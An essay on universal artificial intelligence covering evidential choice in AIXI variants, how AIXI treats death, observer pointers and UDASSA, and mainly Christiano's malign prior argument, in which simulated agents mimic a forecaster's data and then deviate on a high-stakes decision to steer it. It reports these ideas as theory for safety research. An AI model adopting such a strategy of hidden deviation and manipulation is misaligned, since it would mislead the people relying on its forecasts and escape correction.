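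To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it and predicts the percepts that would follow. An action can therefore be evidence about things it doesn't cause, such as the choice of another agent that reasons the same way. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what the action causes.

Suppose two similar agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected score if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. On the causal view, the agent should defect whatever q is, because its choice doesn't affect the other's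 and defecting scores more in either case.

The universal prior tends to raise q. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can reuse the same code for both agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

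The framework relies on two conditions. The first is a grain of truth, which here means that the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own way of choosing actions. The second, called a grain of uncertainty, is that the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. If the agent were certain that it would never press B, it would have to divide by zero to work out what happens after pressing B. The mixture meets this second condition if it includes one universe in which all actions and percepts are random.

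The grain of truth is harder to obtain. Joint AIXI, a variant by Wyeth and Hutter from the same year, also predicts actions and percepts together. It uses an ordinary Solomonoff mixture, which doesn't include joint AIXI's own behaviour because that behaviour isn't lower semicomputable. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem either with a reflective oracle or with a new construction called the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists. It is built for reasoning about agents that also use it, so this solution also depends on something the agents share.

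When both conditions hold, the agents' predictions converge and their behaviour approaches what the framework calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best reply according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Reaching an equilibrium based on the agents' actual similarity requires further conditions.

These repairs include the agent's choices in the world it models, but not its physical limits. A real agent has finite memory and time, and a fault in its hardware can change how it reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that an agent inside its world faces several problems that differ in kind from approximating an ideal. An agent that knows something is computing it may also wonder who is running the computation.

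### When the percepts stop

An agent outside its environment has no body that could be destroyed, so the closest thing to death in the mixture is an environment that stops sending percepts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore interprets the amount by which a semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

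"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent which maximises the value function V behaves as if death were a state with reward 0 for ever. The 0 follows from the formula for V, which adds nothing for percepts that never arrive. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive value. If we subtract 1 from every reward, a life with a reward of 0.5 per step now has a reward of −0.5 per step, while the reward for death is still 0. If all rewards are negative, the same agent chooses certain death whenever an available action leads to it. With an ordinary probability measure, subtracting a constant from every reward would leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

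AIXI also has to estimate its risk of dying, but it only ever sees evidence of safety. Suppose it really has a 1/2 chance of dying at each step. A hypothesis that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but no death, gains a factor of two over the true hypothesis with each step the agent survives. After ten steps, the odds have shifted by a factor of 1,024 in favour of safety. Only the agent's death would count as evidence of danger, and the agent can't observe it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it takes tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

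Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. On their alternative view, lost probability represents ignorance about what comes next. To value an agent's policy, they consider every way of dividing the lost probability among possible continuations and take the worst case. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, so the result is the same as if the agent had died.

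The two interpretations can disagree when the lowest possible reward is above 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 probability that the agent receives neither that reward nor any later percept. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If lost probability means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better.

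If lost probability means ignorance, the rewards continue but the agent doesn't know what they are. Always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 in the worst case, where each missing reward is 1, and 2 in the best case, where each is 2. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, but in this example action 2 is better than action 1 however the lost probability is divided.

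## How a program picks out one stream of observations from a simulated world

The programs in AIXI's mixture only have to output percepts, and whatever else they compute doesn't affect their weight. A physicist would explain a camera's recordings less directly, by describing a whole universe that contains the camera. To predict the camera's pixels, a program that simulates this universe also needs an output rule that specifies which few bits to write.

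### Laws, initial conditions and a pointer

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a formula in which the computer engineer Wei Dai, in order to compare a real planet with simulated copies of it, splits the length of such a program into three parts. Applied to a camera, the formula reads

K(P) + K(ICs | P) + K(pointer | …)

The first term is the length of the shortest program for the laws of physics, P. The second is the number of extra bits needed to specify the initial conditions given the laws. The third is the number of extra bits needed to point to the camera's sensor given the laws and initial conditions. A bit saved on the pointer counts as much as a bit saved on the laws. If the laws involve chance, the program also needs bits to specify the random outcomes that show up in the recordings, but so do rival programs that can't predict those outcomes.

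Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes a similar division. One program, q, generates the universe, and a second, s, reads that universe and produces the observer's data. If the observer is a video camera, s contains the camera's position, its orientation and the way it turns light into bits. Hutter selects the pair with the smallest total length among all pairs that reproduce the data so far.

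If we left out the length of s, the best theory would be useless. A very short program can write the binary numbers one after another, 1 10 11 100 101…, and its output contains every finite string, including a complete digital record of our universe if that record is finite. But the program predicts nothing until we specify where in the output we are. The record, read as a binary number u, is the u-th number in the series, so specifying its place takes as many bits as writing it out. A program that runs all other programs has a milder version of this problem, because specifying which of them generates our universe amounts to stating the laws we wanted to find.

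A model of a larger world can still be better even if it needs a longer pointer s. The Sun-centred model of the planets is simpler than the Earth-centred one, but s has to convert the planets' positions into what an astronomer on Earth sees. If the two models fit equally well, the Sun-centred one is better when it shortens q by more bits than the conversion adds to s.

### Why the pointer may cost the most

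Hutter's own estimates make the pointer look almost free.

| What the program specifies | Hutter's estimate |
|---|---|
| Known physics, as an ordinary computer program | 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits |
| The Sun, among all the stars that have ever existed | 75 bits |
| The Earth, among eight planets | 3 bits |
| One person, among seven billion | 33 bits |

The last three rows add up to 111 bits, but that only covers choosing entries from lists. A simulation of particles doesn't come with a list of stars or people, so the program also needs a procedure for recognising stars, planets and human beings.

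The program can avoid those concepts by using coordinates to locate the camera's sensor. It takes about 300 bits to pick out one cubic millimetre of the observable universe, and about 70 more to pick out one millisecond of its history. But the sensor moves as the Earth turns and as people carry the camera around, so the program also has to track the sensor and convert its physical state into the right bits.

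*response to what does the universal prior actually look like* gives an example set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states. A hard drive in such a world would be a complicated pattern of cells moving across the grid, and each stored bit would be the magnetisation of a small piece of that pattern. The instructions that update single cells don't involve magnetisation, so reading a recording takes the many extra states mentioned earlier.

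Nobody has a reliable figure for this decoding. The estimate for physics could also fall a long way. Hutter guesses that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, and the same online exchange includes a hypothetical in which the laws are simple enough for a Turing machine with 22 states. With one tape and binary symbols, that machine's instruction table would fit in about 300 bits, fewer than the coordinates alone need. If the laws are that simple, which I don't assume, it seems plausible to me that the pointer would make up most of the program, because simple laws don't simplify the wiring of a particular camera.

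The length of a pointer also depends on what the program can already use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* lists several strings that lead to the text of *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, and the words "Text of Hamlet", which are enough for someone who knows where to find it. A universal machine with a built-in routine for reading hard drives would likewise need only a short pointer to the camera's recordings.

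### Four ways to predict what someone types

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type next.

| What the program simulates | What it has to describe | What it has to point to |
|---|---|---|
| The person and their surroundings | The detailed state of a brain and a room | The keyboard in the room |
| The Earth | The detailed state of a planet | One person among billions |
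| The universe from its beginning | Laws and initial conditions | One person in a universe |
| Another universe that simulates ours | That universe's laws and initial conditions | The right simulation, and the person inside it |

The first program simulates the least but may well be longer than the third, because it has to contain a description of the person's brain, along with any phone calls and news that reach the room from outside. In the third program, all of this develops from the initial conditions, though if the laws involve chance, the program also has to pick out the right history. Xu thinks the third program may be the shortest of the four, even though picking out the typing is likely to be very complicated.

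The fourth program produces our observations indirectly, by simulating another universe in which someone is simulating ours, much as some programs in python^10 go through exec. It outweighs the others if the other universe is simple enough to make up for the extra code needed to find our universe inside it. Whoever runs the simulation there could also alter it, and the argument about simulated agents starts from this possibility.

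The third program has to compute nearly fourteen billion years of history before the first keystroke. This doesn't reduce its weight, because the universal prior weights programs only by their length. A program that writes x after 10^100 steps contributes as much to M(x) as an equally long program that writes x immediately.

A long wait doesn't have to make the program longer either. The number 10^(10^10) has more than ten billion digits, but we can write it with a few symbols, whereas a typical hundred-digit number takes about 330 bits. Xu also mentions the busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. A program can wait that long by running the record-holding machine, whose instruction table is short. These numbers eventually outgrow every computable function of n.

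Most numbers, like most strings, have no short description. The time at which someone happened to switch on a camera probably doesn't have one either. A starting time with a short description is useful mainly when the exact time doesn't matter, or when agents inside the world can prepare for it.

### Bridge rules

A bridge rule, or bridge hypothesis, links a description of a world to an observer's data. For example, physics describes voltages and magnetic fields, and a bridge rule specifies which of them count as a 0 or a 1 in the data. Bensinger discusses such rules in a series of essays on naturalised induction, the project of describing a reasoner that is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

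Two programs can simulate exactly the same physics and still make different predictions. Suppose a computer has received pictures from camera A for a year. One program's bridge rule follows camera A, and another's follows whatever device is plugged into the computer. Both programs have output the same bits so far. If someone is about to replace A with camera B and put A in a drawer, the first program predicts darkness and the second predicts B's view. Just before the swap, the odds between the two programs depend on the lengths of their bridge rules. The first pictures after the swap rule out one of them.

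The universal prior does not favor bridge rules that read observations from a computer or a brain. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that the observations could equally come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a program needs some bits to specify that the sensor is attached to a robot or a brain. A person using the prior would already know this, because anything that makes predictions about our universe is itself part of it.

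### Weighting observers by the length of their pointers

If a universe contains several people with exactly the same experiences, each of them may wonder which one they are. One proposal in anthropics, the study of such questions, gives each observer a weight that depends on the length of the program that locates them. According to a wiki entry, *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first made this proposal on an internet mailing list, and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) summed it up as the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption, hence the name UDASSA.

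An observer-moment is a stretch of experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Under the assumption, people should regard their present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with odds set by the universal prior. *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and a pointer that selects the observer. If one person's pointer is ten bits longer than another's in the same universe, that person has about a thousandth of the other's weight. Copies count separately, so two copies with equally long pointers give their shared experience twice the weight that one copy would.

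The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for UDASSA starts from the fact that the universal prior assigns probabilities to data. If Bob sees red and Sally sees blue in the same universe, the probability of that universe doesn't determine which colour appears in the data. Anyone who applies Solomonoff induction to their own experience therefore already needs some way to weight observers.

This weighting can also handle infinite populations, where equal weights couldn't add up to 1. Suppose, as in one of Carlsmith's examples, that identical people occupy numbered rooms, and that the pointer to each person is a room number. One standard code uses one bit for the number 1, three bits for 2 and 3, five bits for 4 to 7, and so on. Room 1 then has a weight of 1/2, room 2 has 1/8 and room 10 has 1/128. Even with infinitely many rooms, the weights add up to 1, and the people beyond room 1,000,000 together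 get about a millionth of the total.

The falling weights also limit how much a theory gains by predicting more people. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, a universe becomes more probable in proportion to the number of people in it who share your experiences, so a theory that predicts a trillion times as many such people could beat a much better supported one. Under the room code, the extra people would add very little to the theory's probability.

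Carlsmith mentions a similar hope about Boltzmann brains, which are brains assembled by random fluctuations, with false memories. A sufficiently large universe might contain more of them than ordinary brains. But finding n bits of particular memories in random noise means searching roughly 2^n places, so the pointer needs about n bits. Ordinary brains have memories that reflect a lawful world, so a program can often produce them from a much shorter description.

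Carlsmith nevertheless ends up sceptical. With only two rooms, the code above gives each occupant an 80% chance of being in room 1, although the occupants differ only in their room number. Carlsmith imagines offering both a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. At these odds, each expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = $10, so both accept, and together they lose $40. Some supporters reply that the weights measure how much one cares about each person. Carlsmith answers that caring less about someone because of a room number looks like arbitrary prejudice.

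The objection is a strong criticism of UDASSA, but users of the universal prior can't avoid it just by declining to discuss identity. If the occupants are about to see their room numbers, each occupant's number is the next part of their data, and the prior has to give it some probability.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can work out which pointers are shortest. Suppose a coin toss creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails. If every person's pointer has the same length, three equally weighted people fit the data, and the probability of heads is 1/3. If the shortest program instead selects an observer at random from whichever universe it simulates, the two people share the weight of the tails universe, and the probability of heads is 1/2. Other pointers might use landmarks or birth order. Carlsmith worries that supporters will assume whichever pointer gives the answer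 they already wanted.

The shortest program may not have separate parts for the world and the pointer. For example, it could reuse the bits that encode the laws as a coordinate. A pointer to a particular quark might also be much shorter than a pointer to a person, which raises the question of why we are people at all. *Summary of UDASSA* restricts the comparison to objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This excludes quarks, but the restriction is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the lengths of programs.

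Finney's version also leaves unclear how one observer-moment leads to the next. *Realism about the external world* describes a related view, Algorithmic Idealism, that starts from a person's present state. In one example, someone expects to be scanned while asleep and reproduced in a simulation as many slightly different copies. Even with a complete physical description of the copies, the person can't work out which one to expect to wake up as. Algorithmic Idealism assigns higher probability to futures that are more compressible given the person's present state.

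Dai eventually gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies instead of first working out which observer one is. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warned that an AI built on UDASSA could never accept that something uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. Dai still thought the proposal could be a step towards a more general account of rationality.

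## The argument that simulated agents could steer the predictions

The intended model is the program that simulates our world and reads the actual camera sensor. Specifying which camera to read takes many bits, which leaves room for competing programs. Paul Christiano's malign prior argument, made in a 2016 blog post, is that programs containing simulated agents would be among the strongest competitors, because the agents could deliberately output the camera's data. They could also stop copying the camera at a moment of their choosing, which would change the prediction.

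Christiano imagined a forecaster in 2020 who collects bits from a camera, conditions the universal prior on them and uses the forecasts to make economic decisions. The argument goes like this:

1. A short program computes a world with simple laws and runs it for an enormous time. Life appears somewhere, spreads, and eventually controls much of that world.
2. Some civilisation there works out its own physics and finds that a short program could compute it. It realises that its behaviour may affect the output of one of the programs in the universal prior.
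3. It works out the simplest ways in which an output rule might read bits from its world, such as checking one location at regular intervals, and takes control of some of those locations.
4. It searches other worlds for people who use a universal prior to make important decisions, and works out what data they will have seen.
5. It picks one of these cases at random, with better odds for the more important ones, and writes the matching data at the locations it controls.
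6. If the data match the forecaster's, the program survives conditioning. At a moment that matters, the civilisation writes something other than what the camera is about to record.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the third step by putting us in the position of the simulated agents. One program in the universal prior simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, writes a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but agents in Conway's Game of Life could look for shorter output rules. A rule that reads a cell that was alive at the start is probably shorter than one that reads an arbitrary cell, and copying the cell's state takes less code than reversing it. Critics doubt that the agents could learn enough about the output rule to exploit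 it.

The agents' motive would be to influence other worlds. Suppose the forecaster is deciding which program to write and run next. A false forecast might persuade the forecaster to run one that contains the agents. Most civilisations may have no interest in this, but the argument needs only a few that do. If one in a thousand tries it, the description that goes through the agents' world grows by only about 10 bits. The attempt might also take few resources, since the agents would only have to control a few small regions of their world.

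### Can agents reach a simple channel?

The simplest rule for reading output from a simulated world starts at the world's first moment, long before life exists, so the agents can't affect the beginning of the output. Most of a large universe may also be too far away for them to reach.

According to Xu, Christiano replies that the intended model can't read our universe from the first moment either, because the camera's recordings start billions of years later. The agents' channel only has to be simple compared with other channels that predict the data equally well. A late starting time also adds little to a program's length if the number has a short description.

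An output rule could also wait for a signal, such as a particular 100-bit pattern, before it starts writing. That pattern would turn up by chance about once in 10^30 random readings, so a civilisation would have plenty of time to prepare. But the pattern makes the program longer, and the agents would have to guess it.

Speed raises a similar problem. If the rule reads a cell at every tick of the simulated clock, no civilisation can simulate a planet between one reading and the next. Xu suggests that the agents could do all the simulating first, store the results and broadcast them later. If the laws of their world don't let them set a cell at every tick, they would have to use a slower channel with a longer rule. These replies show that late and slow channels can still compete, but not how many bits such a channel needs.

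### Mikulik's premise and conclusion

Most of the later debate has taken place in online posts. An index called *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten of them, published between 2018 and 2025. In one from July 2018, Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to a premise and a conclusion:

- **Premise:** For some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a machine that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string than to specify the intended model.
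- **Conclusion:** The machine containing the reasoner therefore supplies most of the prior probability of those strings.

The conclusion follows from the premise by simple arithmetic, since making a program one bit shorter doubles its weight. The dispute is about the premise. Mikulik found the premise very plausible for some strings but doubted that agents dominate the universal prior as a whole.

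The premise can be true without giving the agents much power. Let x be the camera's data so far, and suppose the camera is about to record a 1. The correct continuation is x1, but the agents want the forecaster to expect x0. Their programs plausibly make x0 more probable, but if they only raise the forecast for a 0 from 10^(−40) to 10^(−30), the forecaster won't notice. To steer a decision, the agents need x0 to have a probability comparable to that of x1, so their programs need a total weight comparable to that of the intended model.

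One objection is that a program that copies n bits from a camera and then deviates must be longer than one that keeps copying because, as in the sunrise example, it would seem to need a description of n. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws, the starting state and the output rule, not the agents' plan. The plan develops inside the simulated world, as the weather does, and two programs of the same length can produce civilisations with opposite intentions.

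This reply works, but only some of the civilisations that copy the camera will deviate at the decision in question. If one in 32 does, the weight behind the deviation is 5 bits lower than the agents' total. By contrast, a program with a typical switching point written into it needs more bits to specify that point as the record gets longer. Agents can choose their moment by the importance of the decision, so a billion uneventful bits beforehand don't make their program any longer.

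### The importance update

The agents gain an advantage by ignoring most of the data they could imitate. Suppose a world contains 2^40 sensors, about a trillion, so that pointing to any one of them takes 40 bits, and one sensor in 2^10, about a thousand, supplies data for an important decision made with a universal prior. If the agents choose only among those 2^30 sensors, with equal probability, each has a probability of 2^(−30), which corresponds to 30 bits. That is 10 bits fewer than the ordinary pointer takes. The agents contribute nothing to forecasts for the other sensors, which they have no reason to care about.

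This gain is the importance update, which the sources call the anthropic update. The agents don't need to do better than every other predictor on all possible data, which no predictor can do. Christiano, in a post quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds a second restriction. The agents should look for people whose version of the prior gives the agents' own world a lot of weight, because they have the most influence there. The choice of universal machine therefore helps determine which agents take an interest in a forecaster.

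Xu puts numbers on both restrictions:

| What the agents require of a target | Share that qualifies | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| A universal machine that favours the agents' world | One in a million to one in a billion | 20 to 30 |
| An important decision | One in a thousand | 10 |
| Both | One in a billion to one in a trillion | 30 to 40 |

Both shares are guesses. Xu is unsure about the first and calls the second conservative. If both guesses are right, agents who meet both restrictions give each remaining target between a billion and a trillion times as much weight as they would by spreading their effort evenly.

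The forecaster might be able to remove part of this gain. Xu considers letting precise details of history determine which universal machine the forecaster uses. Agents would then have to simulate that history accurately to know whether the machine favoured their world. Otherwise, no civilisation could gain the first 20 to 30 bits. The defence fails if some civilisations can run this simulation, or if civilisations that favour different machines coordinate.

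*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that ordinary Solomonoff induction can't make the importance update. It sets each program's weight by its length, before anyone specifies what the data will be used for. A program without agents could still be written to find an important decision made with a universal prior and output the data behind it. But it would need code that recognises decisions, priors and importance. Christiano thinks this code would take more bits than specifying a simple world in which evolution produces beings who can recognise them.

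### How simple is a world with agents?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the Game of Life to estimate the length of the agents' program.

| Item | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | The shortest known program in the most favourable language |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | A guess |
| Rule for reading one cell at long intervals | 2 bytes | A guess |
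| All three together | About 16 bytes | The sum, rounded up |
| Any world with suitable agents | 10 to 1,000 bytes | A guess, based on this example |
| Information in the data before an important decision | At least a million bytes | A guess |

The eight bytes for the starting pattern describe a square of 64 cells, each on or off. Xu mentions that a pattern of ten cells can grow for ever, and that in a variant of the game a pattern of twelve cells copies itself. These examples show that growth and copying need very little information, but they aren't evidence that 64 cells are enough for a civilisation.

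The figure for the rules also depends heavily on the language. Other short programs for the Game of Life take 32, 39 or 96 bytes. Xu uses the smallest because the agents can concentrate on forecasters whose machines make their world simple. But a particular forecaster's machine might need the 96-byte version for the same world.

The comparison with a million bytes is misleading because it doesn't show whether the agents' program is shorter than the intended model. A commenter objected that the agents' program should be compared with the intended model, which in an orderly world is much shorter than the raw data. Xu answered that the figure refers to the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. But then the agents' program must also be at least a million bytes long, because it outputs the same data. Specifying their world may take only sixteen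 of those bytes, and the rest would be used to select the right target.

### From bits to odds

If the agents and the intended model have both predicted all the data perfectly, the odds between them depend only on the lengths of their programs:

odds of agents to intended model = 2^(length of intended model − length of agents' program)

If the agents' program is 10 bits shorter than the intended model, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour, which gives it 99.9% of the weight if we ignore all other programs. If it is 10 bits longer, it has 0.1%. When the agents write a 0 and the intended model predicts a 1, the forecast gives the 0 a probability equal to the agents' program's share of the weight.

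We can count the bits needed to specify a camera in our universe through agents in the Game of Life, and compare them with the bits the intended model needs. Let L be the number of bits needed for our laws and initial conditions. The route through the agents also includes L, because they have to find our universe among all the others they might search (assuming they weight universes as the prior does). Specifying their own world takes Xu's 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The intended model uses about 370 bits to locate the camera by its coordinates in space and time. Suppose our universe contains 2^70 combinations of sensor and moment that meet the agents' requirements, so that picking one takes 70 bits. This last number is invented, and it already includes the importance update.

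| Cost in bits | Intended model | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Our laws and initial conditions | L | L |
| The agents' world and the rule for reading it | 0 | 128 |
| One civilisation in a thousand tries this | 0 | 10 |
| Picking out the camera's data | 370 | 70 |
| Total | L + 370 | L + 208 |

The agents' total is 162 bits lower, so the odds in their favour are about 6 × 10^48 to 1. Replacing the 6-byte program for the Game of Life with the 96-byte one, with everything else unchanged, raises the agents' total by 720 bits, which makes it 558 bits higher than the intended model's. A modest change of programming language thus takes the agents from near-certain control to almost no influence. The example also leaves out the code that turns a sensor's physical state into bits, which would add an unknown number of bits to the intended model's total.

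Agents may not need a second set of laws, however. They could live in a world with the same laws and initial conditions as ours, perhaps at a much later time, and aim only at cameras in worlds like their own. Both programs would then need the L bits only once. The intended model needs another 370 bits, while the agents' program needs another 80 bits plus an output rule that reads a place they control. The agents' program is shorter if that rule takes fewer than 290 bits. Christiano expects it to be much shorter, because the agents would prepare a place that is easy to read, whereas the people who built the camera had no such aim. The argument could therefore hold even if every simple world were lifeless. It depends on how the number of bits needed to read an ordinary camera compares with the number needed to read a signal that someone has made easy to find, and nobody has a reliable estimate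 of either.

### Would the agents cancel each other out?

Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision. If their aims differ, as many might push the forecast up as down. They could foresee this and decide that the effort is pointless.

Xu replies that the weights are probably too unequal for that. A civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than another's has about a thousand times the weight, so one simple world may account for most of the influence under any given machine. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions.

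Even a hundred equally weighted civilisations could share the opportunity to steer the predictions. In Xu's example, each acts with a probability of 1%, so the chance that exactly one acts is about 37%, and the chance that two or more act and interfere with each other is about 26%. The civilisations might also bargain without any contact, if each can predict what the others would agree to. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade.

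Cancellation wouldn't make the forecast accurate either. Suppose agents hold 98% of the weight, split evenly between predicting a 0 and a 1, while the intended model holds the other 2% and assigns a 1 a probability of 100%. The combined forecast gives a 1 a probability of only 51%. The objection works only if the agents decide not to try to steer the forecast, or if each of them copies the camera honestly when it can't win.

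### Can the agents afford the calculation?

The universal prior doesn't penalise programs for running a long time, but agents inside a program would have to simulate other worlds in search of forecasters with resources they could otherwise use for things they value. Xu suggests that this may still be worthwhile, because a single search can serve a great many targets. Civilisations in worlds with abundant computing power could also study simpler worlds using a fairly small share of it. They would need more computing if the forecaster's data depend on fine details of history.

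A 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, makes a more serious objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so no simulated agent can simulate a person who uses it. If the agents instead study people who use a computable approximation, they would be learning about a different predictor, which their output may not affect. A practical approximation would favour programs that give an answer quickly, but the agents' program has to compute the history of a world before it outputs anything useful.

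The essay also raises the problem of nested simulations. If the approximate predictor gives weight to the agents' world, it has to run the program that computes that world. So the agents' simulation of the predictor contains a copy of the agents, who are running the same simulation, and so on. Each level runs slower than the one above it. If the first copy runs at a thousandth of normal speed, after a million years the agents have seen only the first thousand years of their own history. They therefore see the predictor read each bit of their output long after they wrote it.

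A reply in the discussion compares the agents to one of ten experts who advise a government. The expert can guess which signals the government uses to decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Agents could likewise reason about a predictor without running it. The essay's writer answered that a small error may matter a lot in a system that refers to itself. Similarly, a physical model of the air around a wing goes badly wrong if it leaves out the thin layer at the surface, which has a large effect on the forces.

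This objection is weaker for the forecaster's first decision than for later ones. The agents' program survives conditioning as long as it reproduces the forecaster's data, and those data don't depend on the universal prior until the forecaster acts on a forecast. The agents can therefore simulate the forecaster's world up to that point, if that world is computable until then. To find out which false forecast would serve them best, they can try each possible forecast in the simulation and see what the forecaster does. After the first decision, the data may depend on forecasts that no program can compute, which the agents would have to guess.

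The agents also need to believe that such a forecaster exists. This was Mikulik's main remaining doubt, since agents who think nobody acts on the true universal prior have little reason to interfere with it. Xu imagines that every civilisation might discover the malign prior argument and refuse to use the prior, which would leave no one to influence. The agents would still have a target if a civilisation with enormous computing power began to rely on a close approximation of the prior before noticing the danger.

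### The regret bound limits errors, not their timing

The regret bound seems to be a more general defence. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* used it to argue that simulated agents can't keep their influence in the long run. The program that simulates them loses weight whenever they write a bit that the camera doesn't record, so the problem should disappear with enough data.

Suppose the intended model in the balance sheet has 600 bits in total and predicts the data perfectly. The regret bound is then 600 bits, which allows at most 600 forecasts that favour the wrong bit. The agents start with an advantage of 162 bits. If they all write a 0 when the camera is about to record a 1, the forecast gives the 1 a probability of about 2^(−162). This error adds 162 bits of log loss, well within the bound. When the 1 arrives, it eliminates every program that took part, and the intended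 model then dominates the forecast. The forecaster may already have made an irreversible decision by then, even though the theorem holds throughout.

Collecting more data beforehand doesn't prevent this. As long as the agents copy the camera perfectly, their weight relative to the intended model stays the same, however long the record is. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that the agents would presumably save their deviations for late in the sequence, since every deviation the forecaster observes counts against them.

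The same essay gives an example in which the correction comes too late. People give a predictor a string of sensor data and ask for the next bits, which will record what a person in a sealed room says after thinking for a year. They don't want to wait a year, so they act on the forecast. Agents who control the forecast could replace the person's answer with a message designed to manipulate the readers. The true bits arrive a year later and eliminate the agents' programs, but by then the readers have followed the message. If the readers cancel the experiment because they think they already have the answer, the true bits never arrive and the agents lose no weight.

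A reply to the reviewer makes the same point in general terms, that agents can deviate only on important decisions for which nobody learns the right answer. The reply accepts that the malign prior argument matters little if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster makes a million equally important decisions, each based on a forecast of one bit, and learns the right bit after each one. At most 600 of the forecasts (0.06%) can favour the wrong bit. That is a good record if each mistake costs a little money, but not if one mistake can transfer control of everything the forecaster owns.

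The bound may not apply once forecasts affect the data, because a world that responds to the universal prior's forecasts may not be computable, and then there is no 600-bit intended model to compare with. The reviewer concluded that the danger comes from particular settings rather than from Solomonoff induction itself, and expected the danger to disappear in a better theory of embedded predictors, which are part of the world they predict. The reply was sceptical. If a predictor based on a reflective oracle replaced Solomonoff induction, it could model worlds that contain predictors like itself, but agents in its hypotheses could still wait for a decision where nobody would check the answer.

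## Whether simulated agents can know or control a machine's output

Waiting for the right decision helps the agents only if they can choose what their machine writes. In his 2016 post, Christiano assumed that a capable civilisation could do this easily. Michael Cohen, who has written several papers with Hutter (ML Anthology, *Cohen, Michael K*), argued in a May 2021 response that agents simulated on a machine's work tapes can't find out how their behaviour affects the output tape, and so can't control what is written there. Christiano replied in the comments, and they ended up comparing estimates of program length.

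Cohen's argument uses the prior over machines based on their number of states and the ten-state machine described earlier. Cohen's earlier proposal for an AI agent, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, had switched to a prior of this kind after Christiano remarked that the original version behaved strangely over finite times.

### A tape that nobody inside can read

There are 3^80 ways to fill in the output entries in the ten-state machine's table, so specifying its output rule takes about 127 bits. The inhabitants live the same lives and get the same results from every experiment, whichever output rule their machine uses.

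So the inhabitants could learn everything about their machine from physics except its output rule. They might discover that state 7 governs most of what happens in their world, but that is no evidence that the machine writes anything when it is in state 7. If all the rules are equally likely, any guess at the complete rule has a probability of about 2^(−127) of being right, and being cleverer doesn't help because there is no evidence to reason from. Whoever specifies the machine could build true beliefs about the output rule into the inhabitants, but that would take many extra instructions, and the machine would lose most of its weight as a result.

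Cohen also argues from symmetry. Swapping 0 and 1 in all of a machine's output entries produces another machine with the same weight and the same world inside it, but with every output bit flipped. This prior therefore gives any string exactly the same probability as the string with all its bits flipped. In particular, the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the inhabitants do.

Cohen allows the inhabitants one clue. If they assume that someone is running many machines to predict some data and drops each machine at its first mistake, then the fact that they still exist suggests that their machine's output has matched the data so far. But they can't use this clue to find a convenient place to write. If the matching bits came from some simple spot in their world, a much simpler machine could probably have produced the same bits, and that machine would have most of the weight.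 They should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world, which are hard to change. Cohen's best idea for someone in this position is to make the world go the way they would like an observer to think worlds go, for instance by showing that virtue is rewarded.

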